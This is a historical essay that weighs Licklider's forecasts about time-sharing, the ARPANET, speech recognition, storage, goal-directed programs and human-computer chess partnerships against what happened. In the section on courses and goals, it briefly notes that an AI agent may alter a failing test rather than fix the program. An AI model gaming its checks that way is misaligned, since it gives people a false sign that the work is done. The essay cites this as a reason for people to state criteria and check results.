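When Licklider and Taylor published their article in April 1968, ARPA was planning a network of 14 computers. Ordinary telephone lines suited it badly, they explained, because a person at a terminal sends and receives in short bursts with long gaps between them, while telephone companies sold a channel for at least a minute at a time. The plan was to let many users' messages share each line.

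Each site would have a small computer called a message processor. These processors would all be alike and would connect to each other, while the large computers, which differed greatly from one another, would each connect only to the local processor. A message would consist of data and the control information that directed it to its destination. Each processor along the way would store the message briefly, check it for errors and forward it, or have it resent if it arrived damaged. Licklider credited the idea of the separate small computer to Wesley Clark, who had also worked at Lincoln Laboratory.

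According to the article, the first networks would take at least two years, until about 1970, to reach "a significant level of experimental activity". Operational systems might reach critical size in six years, about 1974, if everyone joined in.

Both dates were about right. The ARPANET connected its first four sites in 1969: UCLA, UC Santa Barbara, the Stanford Research Institute and the University of Utah. MIT, Harvard, SDC and BBN were among those that followed, and the network had about 15 sites by the end of 1971. When Licklider returned to ARPA in the mid-1970s, he found the network well established and people using it for serious work. He believed that sometime between 1973 and 1975 it carried as much traffic as AUTODIN, the US military's message system. The ARPANET delivered a message in about two seconds, compared with two hours to two days for AUTODIN.

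The network met delays and resistance. After the first four sites were connected, the software that let their main computers exchange information was not ready until the end of 1971. Roberts needed researchers to spend 10 or 15 per cent of their effort on a network that many considered a diversion. Even Licklider's staff at Project MAC, which he then directed, disliked it. Licklider had hoped to make a big push on the network, but Multics, the successor to CTSS, was behind schedule and he had to spend his time finishing it.

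In the Pelkey interview, Licklider said that in the early 1960s he had not known of the "tremendous difference" between how quickly people can develop a vision and how slowly they can build the hardware and software. Six or eight people, he said, could dream up an imposing system in an evening. He had noticed that the smallest and least ambitious system often won because it was the only one anyone finished. At IBM he had seen a very large time-sharing system attract perhaps two customers, while one about a tenth of its size attracted 50 or 100.

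### Electronic mail

Electronic mail was the ARPANET's great success, and nobody had planned it. Each time-sharing system already had a way for its users to leave messages for each other. *Extending Interactivity* (2019), a history of the period, describes how these systems accidentally became the first online societies. Once the ARPANET connected the machines, people adapted their local mail programs to send messages across it. Ray Tomlinson of BBN wrote the first program to do so in 1971. Licklider doubted there was ever an electronic mail project: "It was just the kind of thing that ..." According to Pelkey, Baran thought mail was largely why the ARPANET stopped being an experiment and became indispensable.

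Email was unplanned, but Licklider and Taylor had foreseen something close to it. They wrote in 1968 that people would stop sending letters and telegrams and would instead identify whose files to link to theirs, perhaps adding a "coefficient of urgency". They were right about the purpose, but people sent each other electronic letters instead of linking files. Between 1963 and 1968, Licklider's idea of the network had changed from a way to borrow programs to a way for people to work together, and the second use proved much more popular.

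The article's other predictions about daily life have a mixed record. As it forecast, people now form communities around common interests as well as location. It also predicted that business trips and telephone calls would become rare. Videoconferencing has replaced many trips, but only after several decades, and business travel remains common. The opening claim, that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face, was at best far too early.

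The evidence for that claim was thin. Licklider and Taylor had attended a project meeting organised by Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute, and judged that the participants did in two days what might normally have taken a week. Nobody ran the same meeting without the computer for comparison. The participants were also all in one room, so the meeting showed at most that a shared screen helps people who are face to face.

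Licklider and Taylor were more careful about costs. They estimated that a connected user would cost about $16 an hour, including $5 for processing, and expected the processing cost to fall below 65 cents within six years. They worried that transmission would then be the largest expense. They also asked whether being online would be "a privilege or a right", because a network open only to a few might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity.

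### Drawing and writing on the same surface

In 1960, Licklider wanted a shared display on which the user would sketch a graph or print in clear capitals, and the machine would replace each letter with a typed one. He gave no date for this but listed it among the prerequisites for symbiosis, for which he allowed about five years.

Laboratories had parts of it by then. Sutherland's Sketchpad, a program he wrote for his doctorate at MIT in the early 1960s, let a person draw on a screen with a light pen. Project MAC had two displays with light pens in 1964, but they had to be in a room next to the computer, and nearly everyone else used a typewriter. At Engelbart's meeting, the participants sat around a square of tables, five to a side, and watched six television monitors. Any participant could use a mouse to move a pointer on all the screens. The monitors were close to the shared wall display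 that Licklider had wanted for teams, though they showed only text.

Ordinary users waited much longer. In 1988 Licklider had a program for drawing diagrams that the computer could run, but found it "prohibitively difficult" to send a diagram to someone else or let them use it remotely. He complained that nobody had developed proper support for any medium other than text. Handheld computers that could read handwriting reached the public in the 1990s. One of the most popular, the PalmPilot, required its owners to learn a simplified alphabet, much as Licklider had expected users to learn to write legibly for the machine. Tablets that accept ordinary handwriting and drawings are now common.

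Licklider was right that such a surface would be useful, but he overestimated how much depended on it. Most people who talk with an AI system today type on a keyboard similar to that of the electric typewriter he found inadequate.

### How much of it was foresight

Taylor's preface to the Digital Equipment Corporation reprint makes the strongest case for Licklider's importance, crediting him more than any other individual with moving computing away from punched cards. Licklider's programme at ARPA had a larger annual budget for computer research than all other government-supported agencies combined, and it laid the foundation for four of the first American graduate programmes in computer science. Taylor was writing a tribute to a friend, co-author and predecessor, but the budget alone would have given Licklider great influence over which forecasts came true.

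That influence was smallest for time-sharing. Working systems existed before Licklider reached ARPA, and McCarthy had argued for them at least as early as he had. But Licklider supported time-sharing although much of the industry disagreed. According to Taylor, most manufacturers and computer center directors called it an inefficient use of machines. IBM declined to build MIT a special time-sharing computer and later, in Licklider's view, recognised this as a mistake. Without ARPA's money, time-sharing would probably still have come, but more slowly and to fewer people.

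The ARPANET is better evidence of Licklider's foresight in one way, because he had left before the project began and others did the work. But they did it from the office he had set up, and one of them had taken up the subject after talking to him. They also built the network largely by connecting research groups he had started to fund. The dates in the 1968 article deserve less credit as predictions, since Taylor was in charge of the network whose progress he was forecasting.

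The thinking center is the nearest thing to a control for the effect of funding on Licklider's forecasts. It depended on putting libraries into computers, which ARPA never funded nearly as heavily as time-sharing, and it arrived decades later than he predicted. This suggests that his record on dates owes a good deal to funding. But his choice of what to fund was also a judgement about the future, and most people with money to spend on computers in 1962 judged differently.

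### The equipment and the partnership

| Forecast | Expected | Equipment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | Under development in 1960 | First demonstrated in 1961; in daily use at MIT from 1963 | Right, but already under way |
| Thinking center | 1970–1975 | Text search routine in the 1980s and 1990s; no single center | Wrong on date and form |
| Network of centers | Undated in 1960; about 1970 and 1974 in the 1968 article | First four sites in 1969; serious use by the mid-1970s | Right, though the later dates were partly a plan |
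| Shared surface for drawing and writing | Undated, but a prerequisite for symbiosis | In laboratories in the 1960s; widely available from the 1990s | Right about the device, wrong that so much depended on it |

The equipment did not produce symbiosis. The builders of Project MAC shared Licklider's aim, which Fano described as "intimate collaboration" in which person and computer each contribute what they do best. But he called the system only a first step towards this. The session he printed shows why. The computer reported that his program was faulty, which was a great convenience, but it did not help him decide which program to write.

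Licklider did not think symbiosis had arrived either. He had once projected it for 1965, but in 1968 he and Taylor wrote that existing computers and programs could do little more than suggest a direction and provide a few early examples. They expected the next generation of systems to offer the smooth interaction needed for a "truly effective man-computer partnership". This counts against starting the interim in 1965.

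*Licklider 1960*, a commentary written 64 years after the paper, dates the change much later still. It describes a long period in which computers did the busy work and people did the thinking, with computers starting to do some of the thinking only in about the year before the commentary was written. If Licklider's list of tasks is the standard, this is too harsh on the decades between, because he deliberately gave computers the busy work.

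## What machines would be able to do: the forecasts against the record

The time-sharing systems and networks of the 1960s gave people access to machines that did only what a program spelled out. In his 1960 paper, Licklider also forecast what machines would become able to do. He discussed when they would recognise speech, how much of the scientific literature they would store, how they might work from a goal instead of a list of steps, and when they would think on their own. These forecasts varied more in accuracy than the ones about access, with some too optimistic and others too cautious.

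### Speech recognition in five years

Speech was Licklider's own field, and his forecast about it was unusually specific. He saw a need for speech recognition because one could hardly take a general or a company president away from work to learn to type, and a general might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision. He thought real-time work with a computer would require about 2,000 words, half of them basic English and half technical terms. Nobody could build a recogniser for that many words in 1960, but he reported that several organisations would happily undertake to develop one in five years, provided that speakers talked clearly, as in dictation, and had no unusual accents.

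Two or three years earlier, the expected wait for speech recognition had been ten or fifteen years, until researchers understood much more about how people produce and hear speech. By 1960, many hoped that computers would speed up that research, and quite a few suspected that a good program could recognise speech without much knowledge of how speech works.

In *Machine recognition of human language*, Lindgren surveyed the field in March 1965, five years after Licklider's paper. He found no machine that could handle continuous speech and thought none likely before the end of the decade. The best-known early recogniser, built by Bell Laboratories in 1952, identified spoken digits correctly 97 to 99 per cent of the time once engineers had adjusted it to one speaker, but 50 to 60 per cent of the time for anyone else. Machines could pick out single sounds if selected speakers pronounced them carefully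 with pauses in between, but the same sounds varied too much in running speech.

In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell proposed another five-year attempt. The goal was a system that accepted continuous speech from many speakers, used 1,000 words (half of Licklider's vocabulary) on one restricted task, and got the meaning wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. ARPA paid five institutions to try. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the systems that his group at Carnegie Mellon University built. The first, Hearsay-I, got 45 per cent of words wrong over a range of tasks in 1972. It got only 7 per cent wrong on spoken chess moves, because its builders had trained it carefully for them and it could use the board position to reject moves that made no sense.

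Harpy, which the group demonstrated in September 1976, met the goal. It had a 1,011-word vocabulary for retrieving documents and got 3 per cent of words and 5 per cent of meanings wrong. Its builders had compiled all the permitted sentences and their pronunciations into a single network. As Harpy processed a recording, it compared the sounds with the paths through this network and at each point kept only the paths that fitted nearly as well as the best one. This method, called beam search, limits the number of possible sentences the program has to consider.

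Harpy's restricted grammar helped a great deal. Another of the group's systems, Hearsay-II, got 16 per cent of sentences wrong with that grammar and 42 per cent wrong with a more complex one. The project also started eleven years after Licklider's paper and had a more modest goal than his forecast. Still, Reddy could fairly call it one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget.

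Expectations outside the laboratories were higher. In *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication*, a RAND Corporation report for ARPA, Turn (1974) expected speech to become a technically and economically feasible way to use computers "in a few years". But Grudin dates the end of ARPA's speech programme to 1975, the year after Turn's report and the year before Harpy's demonstration.

Machines passed a vocabulary of 2,000 words sometime in the next decade. *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984) describes an experimental IBM system for dictating office letters. It had a 5,000-word vocabulary and recognised more than 94 per cent of words correctly, but the speaker had to pause after each one. By 1987 IBM had a 20,000-word version running on a personal computer with added signal processors (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, *Experiments with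 the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer*, 1987). Organisations had offered to do the job in five years, but it took more than 16 and at most 24.

Speech recognition took longer still to reach ordinary use. Spicer's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (2021), a history from the Computer History Museum, dates the first general-purpose program for continuous dictation on home computers to 1997. It could take down 100 words a minute after its owner had trained it. During the 2010s, voice assistants spread to phones and household devices, and by 2017 the best systems had reached an error rate of about 5 per cent, roughly that of a human listener. They still had trouble with accents and covered only a handful of the world's languages.

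*A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) explains that the main advance missing in 1976 was statistical. Researchers replaced rules about language with programs that estimated from recordings how probable each sound was in each context, then searched for the most probable sequence of words. These models worked once they had thousands of hours of speech and trillions of words of text to learn from, although linguists had objected that they were far too simple to represent a language. So the people who suspected in 1960 that a program could do without much knowledge of speech were right about the method but wrong about the date, because the method needed far more data and computing power than anyone then had.

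### What a computer could afford to remember

In 1960, Licklider planned to store only figures and references in computers, because he expected billions of bits to cost billions of dollars "unless things change markedly". He did not expect computers to hold trillions of words, but he hoped they would help people find, deliver and return the books that contained the rest.

Storage became much cheaper. In *Towards a Nationally Available Complete Electronic Library* (1979), McCarthy cited an offer of a 1.2-gigabyte storage unit for $24,000, or $20,000 a gigabyte. It could hold 2,400 books, by his figure of 500,000 bytes per book. HumanProgress' *Vastly cheaper computation* puts the price of disk storage in late 2018 at about two cents a gigabyte.

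| Year | Price of storage | Cost of storing one book |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | About $1 a bit, by Licklider's rough figures | $4 million |
| 1979 | $24,000 for 1.2 gigabytes | $10 |
| 2018 | About 2 cents a gigabyte | One thousandth of a cent |

The first row makes the fall look larger than it was, because Licklider was speaking loosely and probably thinking of fast memory, which costs much more than disks. But even between 1979 and 2018, the price fell by a factor of about a million, before adjusting for inflation.

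In 1960 Licklider called books "among the most beautifully engineered" components in existence. Five years later, in *Libraries of the Future*, he still admired the printed page but wanted a device to replace the book, which he now rated only fair for storing information and poor for finding it again. He estimated that the solid literature of one scientific subfield, leaving out popular and ephemeral work, came to a thousand books or a billion characters, and that there were about a thousand subfields. If the largest fast memories kept doubling in size every two years, he wrote, one could hold a subfield in 1985 and all solid science and technology by about 1996.

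The second date does not follow from the first. Holding a thousand times as much takes ten more doublings, and at two years each that gives 2005. Licklider seems to have switched to a doubling every year partway through. The forecast was still far closer than the one in his 1960 paper. All that literature would come to about a terabyte, an eighth of the capacity of the $199 disk that HumanProgress used as its example, although fast memory of that size remained much more expensive.

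By the 1990s the price of storage was no longer the main reason not to store books on computers. In *Technology, Networks, and the Library of the Year 2000*, Saltzer (1992) expected that by 2000 the hardware to put a whole library online as page images would cost about as much as running the library for a year.

Licklider's 1960 plan to leave full text on the shelves was an error that affected more than libraries. A computer that holds only figures and references can look things up for a person who already knows roughly what to ask, but the language models behind today's AI systems acquired their abilities from full text.

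### Courses and goals

Licklider's worry about language was that people give computers "courses", or step-by-step instructions, but give each other goals. Someone who sets a goal gives some reason for doing the task and a way to tell when it is finished. He wrote that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with the route specified in detail.

Licklider saw two ways to instruct computers by stating goals. One was to write programs that find their own steps, such as hill-climbing programs, which make a small change and keep it if it brings the result closer to the goal. He expected computers to devise their own procedures for reaching stated goals "in due course", but judged that such programs had so far achieved nothing of substance.

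The other way was for the user to call up ready-made routines by name and string them together as the work went along. Fredkin had proposed a form of memory, the trie, that suited this. It stores a name one character at a time along a branching path that ends in directions to whatever the name stands for. Entering "matrix multiplication" could retrieve a program for multiplying matrices. Licklider thought this approach was simpler and could succeed sooner, but that people had neglected it because existing computers could do little with it.

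Licklider correctly expected that people would be able to combine ready-made programs by name before computers could work out their own procedures for reaching a stated goal. By the mid-1970s, users of the Unix operating system could type the names of several small programs on one line and have each pass its output to the next. Users still had to plan the sequence themselves, although each step did more of the work.

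Programs that find their own steps for a wide range of goals became practical only in the 2020s, with AI agents. In an agent, a language model receives a goal in ordinary language, chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again, until the agent meets the goal or stops without meeting it. An agent asked to repair a faulty program might search the files, edit one, run the tests and use the error messages to choose the next edit.

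Agents combine Licklider's two approaches. An agent's language model is trained by a form of hill-climbing, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers in small steps that improve the model's score. When the agent runs a search or a test, it calls a ready-made routine by name, as Licklider's user would have done. But the model chooses the routines and their order, which Licklider had expected the person at the console to do.

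Licklider's point about the criterion has become more important as a result. An agent asked to make a failing test pass may alter the test instead of repairing the program, whereas a human assistant would usually understand what the test was for. The person therefore has to state the criterion carefully and check the result, both of which he assigned to people.

Agents fit his purpose less well. He wanted people to be able to give computers goals so that they could cooperate with them in real time. Giving an agent a goal and returning hours later to check the result is closer to automation than to that kind of cooperation, and it is possible because the machine needs so little guidance.

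### Thinking alone by 1980

The Air Force study group did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Read strictly, this only rules out an earlier date, and the group was right about that. But Licklider treated 1980 as the year such machines would arrive, and they had not arrived by then.

Muehlhauser quotes a historian who judged that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine "seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s". Many researchers had given up on general problem-solvers and turned to expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow kind of problem. The first commercial success, R1, helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders for computers, which was useful work but far from directing a battle. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

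The US military's own plans are better evidence. In 1983, three years after the study group's date for machine thinking of military significance, ARPA, by then called DARPA, sharply increased its spending on AI. Researchers in its new programme were still promising a vehicle that would drive itself, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. By Grudin's figures, the programme's annual funding reached $400 million in 1988, in 2009 dollars.

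In between, funding for AI had slumped, beginning with cuts to single lines of research. The US government cancelled its machine translation projects after an advisory committee reported in 1966 that there was no prospect of usable machine translation of scientific text. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many small units, had severe limits, and money for work on them almost disappeared. In 1973 James Lighthill's report on AI led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. ARPA cut back at about the same time. Grudin notes that the agency's investments in time-sharing and networking had been very successful and those in AI had not, so Licklider's nearer-term projects helped to make his long-term one look bad.

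Historians disagree about how deep this slump was. Grudin describes an "AI winter" of almost a decade from the mid-1970s. Muehlhauser cites another history that calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept total funding from government and industry up. Another slump came at the end of the 1980s, after the expert-system boom.

The funding cuts probably explain only part of why the date was missed. The computer designer Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" as a first-year student in 1974. When he joined it a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems. More money would not have supplied the data and computing power that learning systems turned out to need. The cut to neural networks may have done the most harm, since speech recognition and much else eventually depended on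 them.

### The end of secondary status

Licklider assigned computers a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis, pattern-matching and recognising relevance, and did not say when that status would end. It ended at different times for different tasks.

Machines overtook doctors in narrow diagnosis surprisingly early. In the early 1970s a program in Leeds, England, identified the cause of acute abdominal pain more often than the hospital's senior clinicians. The program chose from a short list of causes by calculating probabilities from earlier cases, and doctors still examined the patients and recorded the findings. Broad diagnosis remained a human strength until the 2020s, when AI systems began to outperform physicians on difficult written cases.

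Machines took over judging relevance around 2000 because no staff could have ranked millions of web pages for each query, although a person could still judge a single page better than a search engine could. In pattern recognition, neural networks passed an estimate of human accuracy on a standard test of sorting photographs in 2015, and speech recognition reached the human error rate by 2017.

Licklider gave machines a secondary role, which described them well for about half a century, longer than he expected the partnership between people and computers to last. He was too cautious only in setting no time limit on that role, although elsewhere in the paper he expected machines to outdo the brain in most of its functions.

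Licklider was early and right about access and communication, where engineers knew what to build and mainly needed money. He was too hopeful about speech, because nobody yet knew how to make machines handle it. He was too cautious about storage because he reasoned from the prices of his day, and about machine judgement because he reasoned from programs that could handle only what their programmers had foreseen.

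The errors about storage and speech are also connected. Cheap storage made it possible to collect the data from which machines learned to recognise speech and, later, to follow instructions in ordinary language. Licklider wanted both abilities to make the computer a better partner. But learning from data also ended the machine's secondary status, so computers became easy to talk to at about the time they could make many of the judgements without a person.

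## Chess: a partnership observed nearly from beginning to end

A machine beat the world chess champion in 1997, a quarter of a century before ordinary people could hold a conversation with one. Players then spent some twenty years trying to make a person and a machine together play better than the machine alone. Comparing the pair with the machine alone could show whether Licklider's interim is over for a given task, and few other fields have such a long record of this comparison.

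Performance in chess is also unusually easy to measure. Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and players have numerical ratings based on their results. Chess programs (engines) search through possible sequences of moves and score the positions they reach, so researchers can also use a strong engine to evaluate individual moves by people and older engines.

### Deep Blue and Advanced Chess

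In 1985, the year he became world champion, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. He narrowly beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996, but lost the 1997 rematch after IBM doubled the machine's processing power. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that contests between people and machines were interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because the computers were too weak before then and too strong afterwards.

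Kasparov responded by trying the machine as a partner. In León, Spain, in 1998, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in which each had a PC with a chess engine and a database of a few million games. Kasparov called this Advanced Chess. The engine would catch tactical mistakes, leaving the player free to plan, which is close to the division of labour Licklider had proposed.

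A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. With computers they drew 3–3, and Kasparov thought the engines had cancelled his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to confirm this, and he admitted that the players had little time to consult their computers. The match also couldn't show whether either player improved on his engine's play, because no engine played alone.

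### Kasparov's claim about process

That comparison became possible in 2005, with the first of eight "freestyle" tournaments on an internet chess server. They are known as the PAL/CSS tournaments, after their sponsor in Abu Dhabi and a German computer-chess magazine. Entrants could use any engines, computers and human helpers, and at first an engine could also play unattended. A person playing with an engine became known as a centaur.

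Machines playing on their own did badly in the first tournament. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two entries by Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, failed to reach the quarter-finals. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who played as ZackS and used three ordinary computers. Their national ratings were 1685 and just under 1400, about a thousand points below those of the grandmasters they beat.

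Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, strong players who had machines but a worse process.

The winners described that process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each investigated different lines, and then they compared the promising ones on two engines whose habits they knew well. They had also prepared thoroughly. In the decisive game against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they played an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, and were still following their preparation at move 17. The phrase "weak human" describes only how they played without computers and leaves out what they knew about openings and engines.

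Later winners were less surprising. In *Freestyle*, Nickel (2008) lists the first seven champions. Five were teams, and three had an international master or a grandmaster on their side. All seven had strong hardware, good opening preparation and advanced knowledge of engines. Only Vasik Rajlich won twice, and he was an international master who had written Rybka, the leading engine of the time. Cramton reached the final of the eighth tournament under another name, though, so the 2005 result was probably not just luck.

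Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, provide a broader test of Kasparov's claim. They followed 112 players through conventional, centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017. In the engine tournaments, people chose and tuned the engines but did not intervene during play. A player's ordinary rating strongly predicted results in conventional games but barely predicted them in centaur games. A good record in centaur chess did predict centaur results, and players whose record was one standard deviation better were about 8 percentage points more likely to win.

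This supports Kasparov's view that working well with an engine is a separate skill from playing well. But Krakowski and colleagues did not compare each centaur with the same engine playing alone, so they didn't establish that this skill improves on the engine's play, and the people in good centaurs might just interfere with the engine less.

Engines alone also did better in the freestyle tournaments than Kasparov's summary suggests. In 2007 a 32-processor machine playing by itself finished first among 112 entrants in the main stage of the sixth tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Rajlich's team then won the final, in which the machine came sixth. The organisers barred unattended engines from the seventh tournament on, partly because they thought such entries defeated the spirit of freestyle. They also judged a person with a machine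 to be "considerably stronger than pure engines". They may well have been right, but the ban removed the best way to test that judgement.

### What centaurs added

Much of the human contribution came before the game. Engines played their first moves from a "book" of stored openings, and a centaur who knew an opponent's engine could steer the game towards positions that engine played badly. During the game, the person decided which lines deserved more time and which engine to trust when two gave different moves.

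People could also sometimes plan further ahead than an engine could search, since an engine might misjudge a move whose benefit came later. The American player Jon Edwards gives an example from correspondence chess, in which opponents take days over each move and may use engines (Edwards, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*). In one of his games, the engines of the time recommended castling on move 21, which would have kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that his opponent could block. Edwards instead moved a rook, which led to a winnable endgame too far ahead for the engines to find, and he won on move 77.

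Players who trusted the engines could go wrong for the same reason. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a centaur who missed a winning queen check because several engines scored it as a draw. The check worked only with a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared about ten moves later. In later tests, one engine took 80 minutes to show the first sign that the move was good, while another found it in three minutes. The player's opponent had noticed it during the game, using a third engine.

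### Regan's comparison of moves

Tournament winners are a small and unusual group, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan analyzed the moves of the whole field. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances of at least 100 moves each from the eight freestyle tournaments with 849 performances by engines in computer-only events of the same years. Regan evaluated the moves with Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, five years after the last freestyle tournament.

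Regan used two main measures:

- **Move-matching** is the percentage of moves on which a player chose the same move as the judge.
- **Average error** is how much worse the player's moves were than the judge's choices, in the judge's own scoring. Regan calculated it both in raw form and scaled to allow for the larger errors that players make when one side is already ahead.

The measures can give conflicting results. A player who always chose the second-best move, losing a hundredth of a pawn each time, would never match the judge's move but would have a very low average error.

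Regan ranked all the performances together. If centaurs and engines had played equally well, freestyle and engine performances should each have filled about half of the top places. Ranked by move-matching, freestyle performances took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by average error, raw or scaled, they took slightly under half.

Thinking time may explain part of the difference. The engines with the lowest average error played in long test matches, many of which allowed them two hours for the first 40 moves. Freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for a whole game, plus a few seconds per move. Another possible explanation is that centaurs usually chose well but occasionally made serious human mistakes. A slip of the mouse lowers the matching score by only one move but can lose a winning position.

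The study has several possible biases. Regan's earlier version used Rybka to judge the moves, and many freestyle teams had played with Rybka, so their moves would have tended to match its choices. Stockfish 4 reduces this problem, because only an ancestor of it existed when the games were played. But it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players often did, so it may have counted some of their deepest moves as errors. The freestyle group also included some engines that had entered alone, which would make centaurs and engines look more alike than they were.

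Another weakness of the rankings is that they cover only the best performances. If freestyle play varied more in quality than engine play, it would fill more of the top places even if it were no better on average. The study is good evidence that the best centaurs found the strongest move more often than engines did, but much weaker evidence that a typical centaur outplayed a typical engine.

### A direct count in 2014

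Arno Nickel, who had reported on the earlier tournaments, directed another in 2014 with 30 invited players. In each round they could play as centaurs or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel counted 96 games between centaurs and unattended engines. The centaurs had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, for a score of 56 per cent.

They had also played white, and so moved first, more often than the engines. If both sides had played white equally often, their score would have been about 54 per cent. Two equally strong sides would produce a gap this large between wins and losses about one time in ten, so the lead is suggestive but not conclusive.

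Twenty of the 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage lay mainly in exploiting the opening, and that it almost vanished if they gained nothing there. Against a private engine running on very powerful hardware, the centaurs broke even, with four wins each and 22 draws. By 2014, people seem to have been adding a little, much of it through preparation. The unattended engines also had some human help, because people had prepared their opening books.

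### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Correspondence players have far more time to contribute than freestyle players did. For a long time they could win many games. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with a score of plus 12, and Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with plus 9.

In the final of the 28th world championship, which ran from 2013 to 2016, 87 per cent of the games were drawn. The champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, won four games and drew twelve. He told an interviewer that success depended on having the patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent", as The Washington Times (2016) reported.

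Edwards won the 32nd championship, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. He writes that one of the wins resulted from a clerical error. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) adds that the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all of his games. The other 120 games in the final produced just one ordinary decisive result. Edwards says strong correspondence events now regularly end without a win.

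His draw with Sergey Osipov in that final gives an idea of what was left for a person to try. Most of the pawns were fixed, and Edwards planned a very slow manoeuvre to lure one of Black's pawns forward three squares. The first square took 37 moves. The next would have taken more than 50 without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50 such moves. He tried another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

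### When the human contribution ended

The case for an early end, around 2013 or 2014, rests on how small the centaurs' lead had become by then and on their failure to beat the best-equipped engine. Edwards, writing in 2023, puts the end later. He said that two years earlier a hard-working player could still outdo the available tools, but that neural-network engines had since changed everything. However, the latest win he cites dates from 2017, and it came against another person using engines. It shows that his ideas were better than his opponent's, but it doesn't show that he was better than an engine playing alone.

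Draws make it very hard to settle the date. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play well enough. Once an engine reliably plays that well, a person can improve its moves without improving its results. The 32nd championship had one real win in 120 games. At that rate, a centaur who won every decisive game would still score only 50.4 per cent, and would need about 700 games to collect six wins and no losses, enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. Correspondence events also include no engines playing without a human for comparison.

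Engine tournaments get around the problem of draws by starting games from unbalanced positions, where one side has a real chance of winning. A match between centaurs and engines from such positions would be much more informative than more draws.

If the partnership began with Advanced Chess in 1998, it lasted somewhere between 15 and 25 years, though the evidence for the later half of that range is mostly one champion's testimony. All of it came after a machine had beaten the world champion, so people could still contribute something to a machine that played better than they did. Other fields may follow a different timetable.

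### Useful moves that nobody can pick out

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) used simulated teams to study how a weaker partner can help a stronger one. Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, stood in for the person. Its partner was Leela, an engine that had learned by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, and draws counted as half a win.

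With Maia and Leela at about the same strength, the scores were as follows.

| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team managed by a strong engine | 48–50% |
| Team managed by a network trained on game results | 54% |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies | 80% |

The engine manager was a much better player than either member of the team. At its strongest setting, it would have scored 94 per cent by playing its own moves, but the team it managed scored only 50 per cent. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because the manager judged each move as if it would be playing the rest of the game itself.

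They then replaced Leela with progressively stronger versions and kept Maia the same. Both realistic managers still achieved synergy when the gap in strength was moderate, but neither did when it was larger. The oracle continued to do much better than Leela alone, even though it used Maia's moves sparingly. So Maia still had a few valuable moves to offer, but no practical method could identify them.

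I would not read too much into the oracle's score, since some of its gain must come from having advance information about the opponent's replies. Maia is also a limited stand-in for a person, since it can't spend a month researching an opening, as Edwards did.

### The contribution moves

In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) argue that the human contribution can shift rather than disappear as machines improve. In early Advanced Chess, people supplied strategy during the game. Later they contributed more by choosing, configuring and supervising engines. Once an engine is far better than people at choosing moves, a person who overrules it is much more likely to weaken its play than improve it.

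This fits the centaurs of 2014, who gained most from their openings. But Ciancarini and Pareschi rely largely on data from Krakowski and colleagues, which end in 2017. Software can also take over the new tasks. Edwards notes that an online database now uses neural networks to evaluate opening moves. The human contribution to chess seems to have shifted to new tasks and then shrunk there too.

Augmentation has lasted longer than synergy, because people can go on learning from chess engines long after they have nothing to add to the engines' play. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero, a self-taught engine, and showed them to four elite grandmasters, who performed better afterwards.

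### What chess leaves out

Chess has fixed rules and a single goal, so players start with the problem already stated. The game doesn't test whether computers can help with formulative thinking, as Licklider wanted them to. The chess record covers only part of the work he gave to people, mainly judging positions and guiding the analysis, and contains almost nothing about setting goals or asking new questions.

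Krakowski and colleagues also point out that chess involves less uncertainty than most business decisions. A centaur learns within hours or months whether a plan worked, but a company or a scientist may wait years and still disagree with others about the result.

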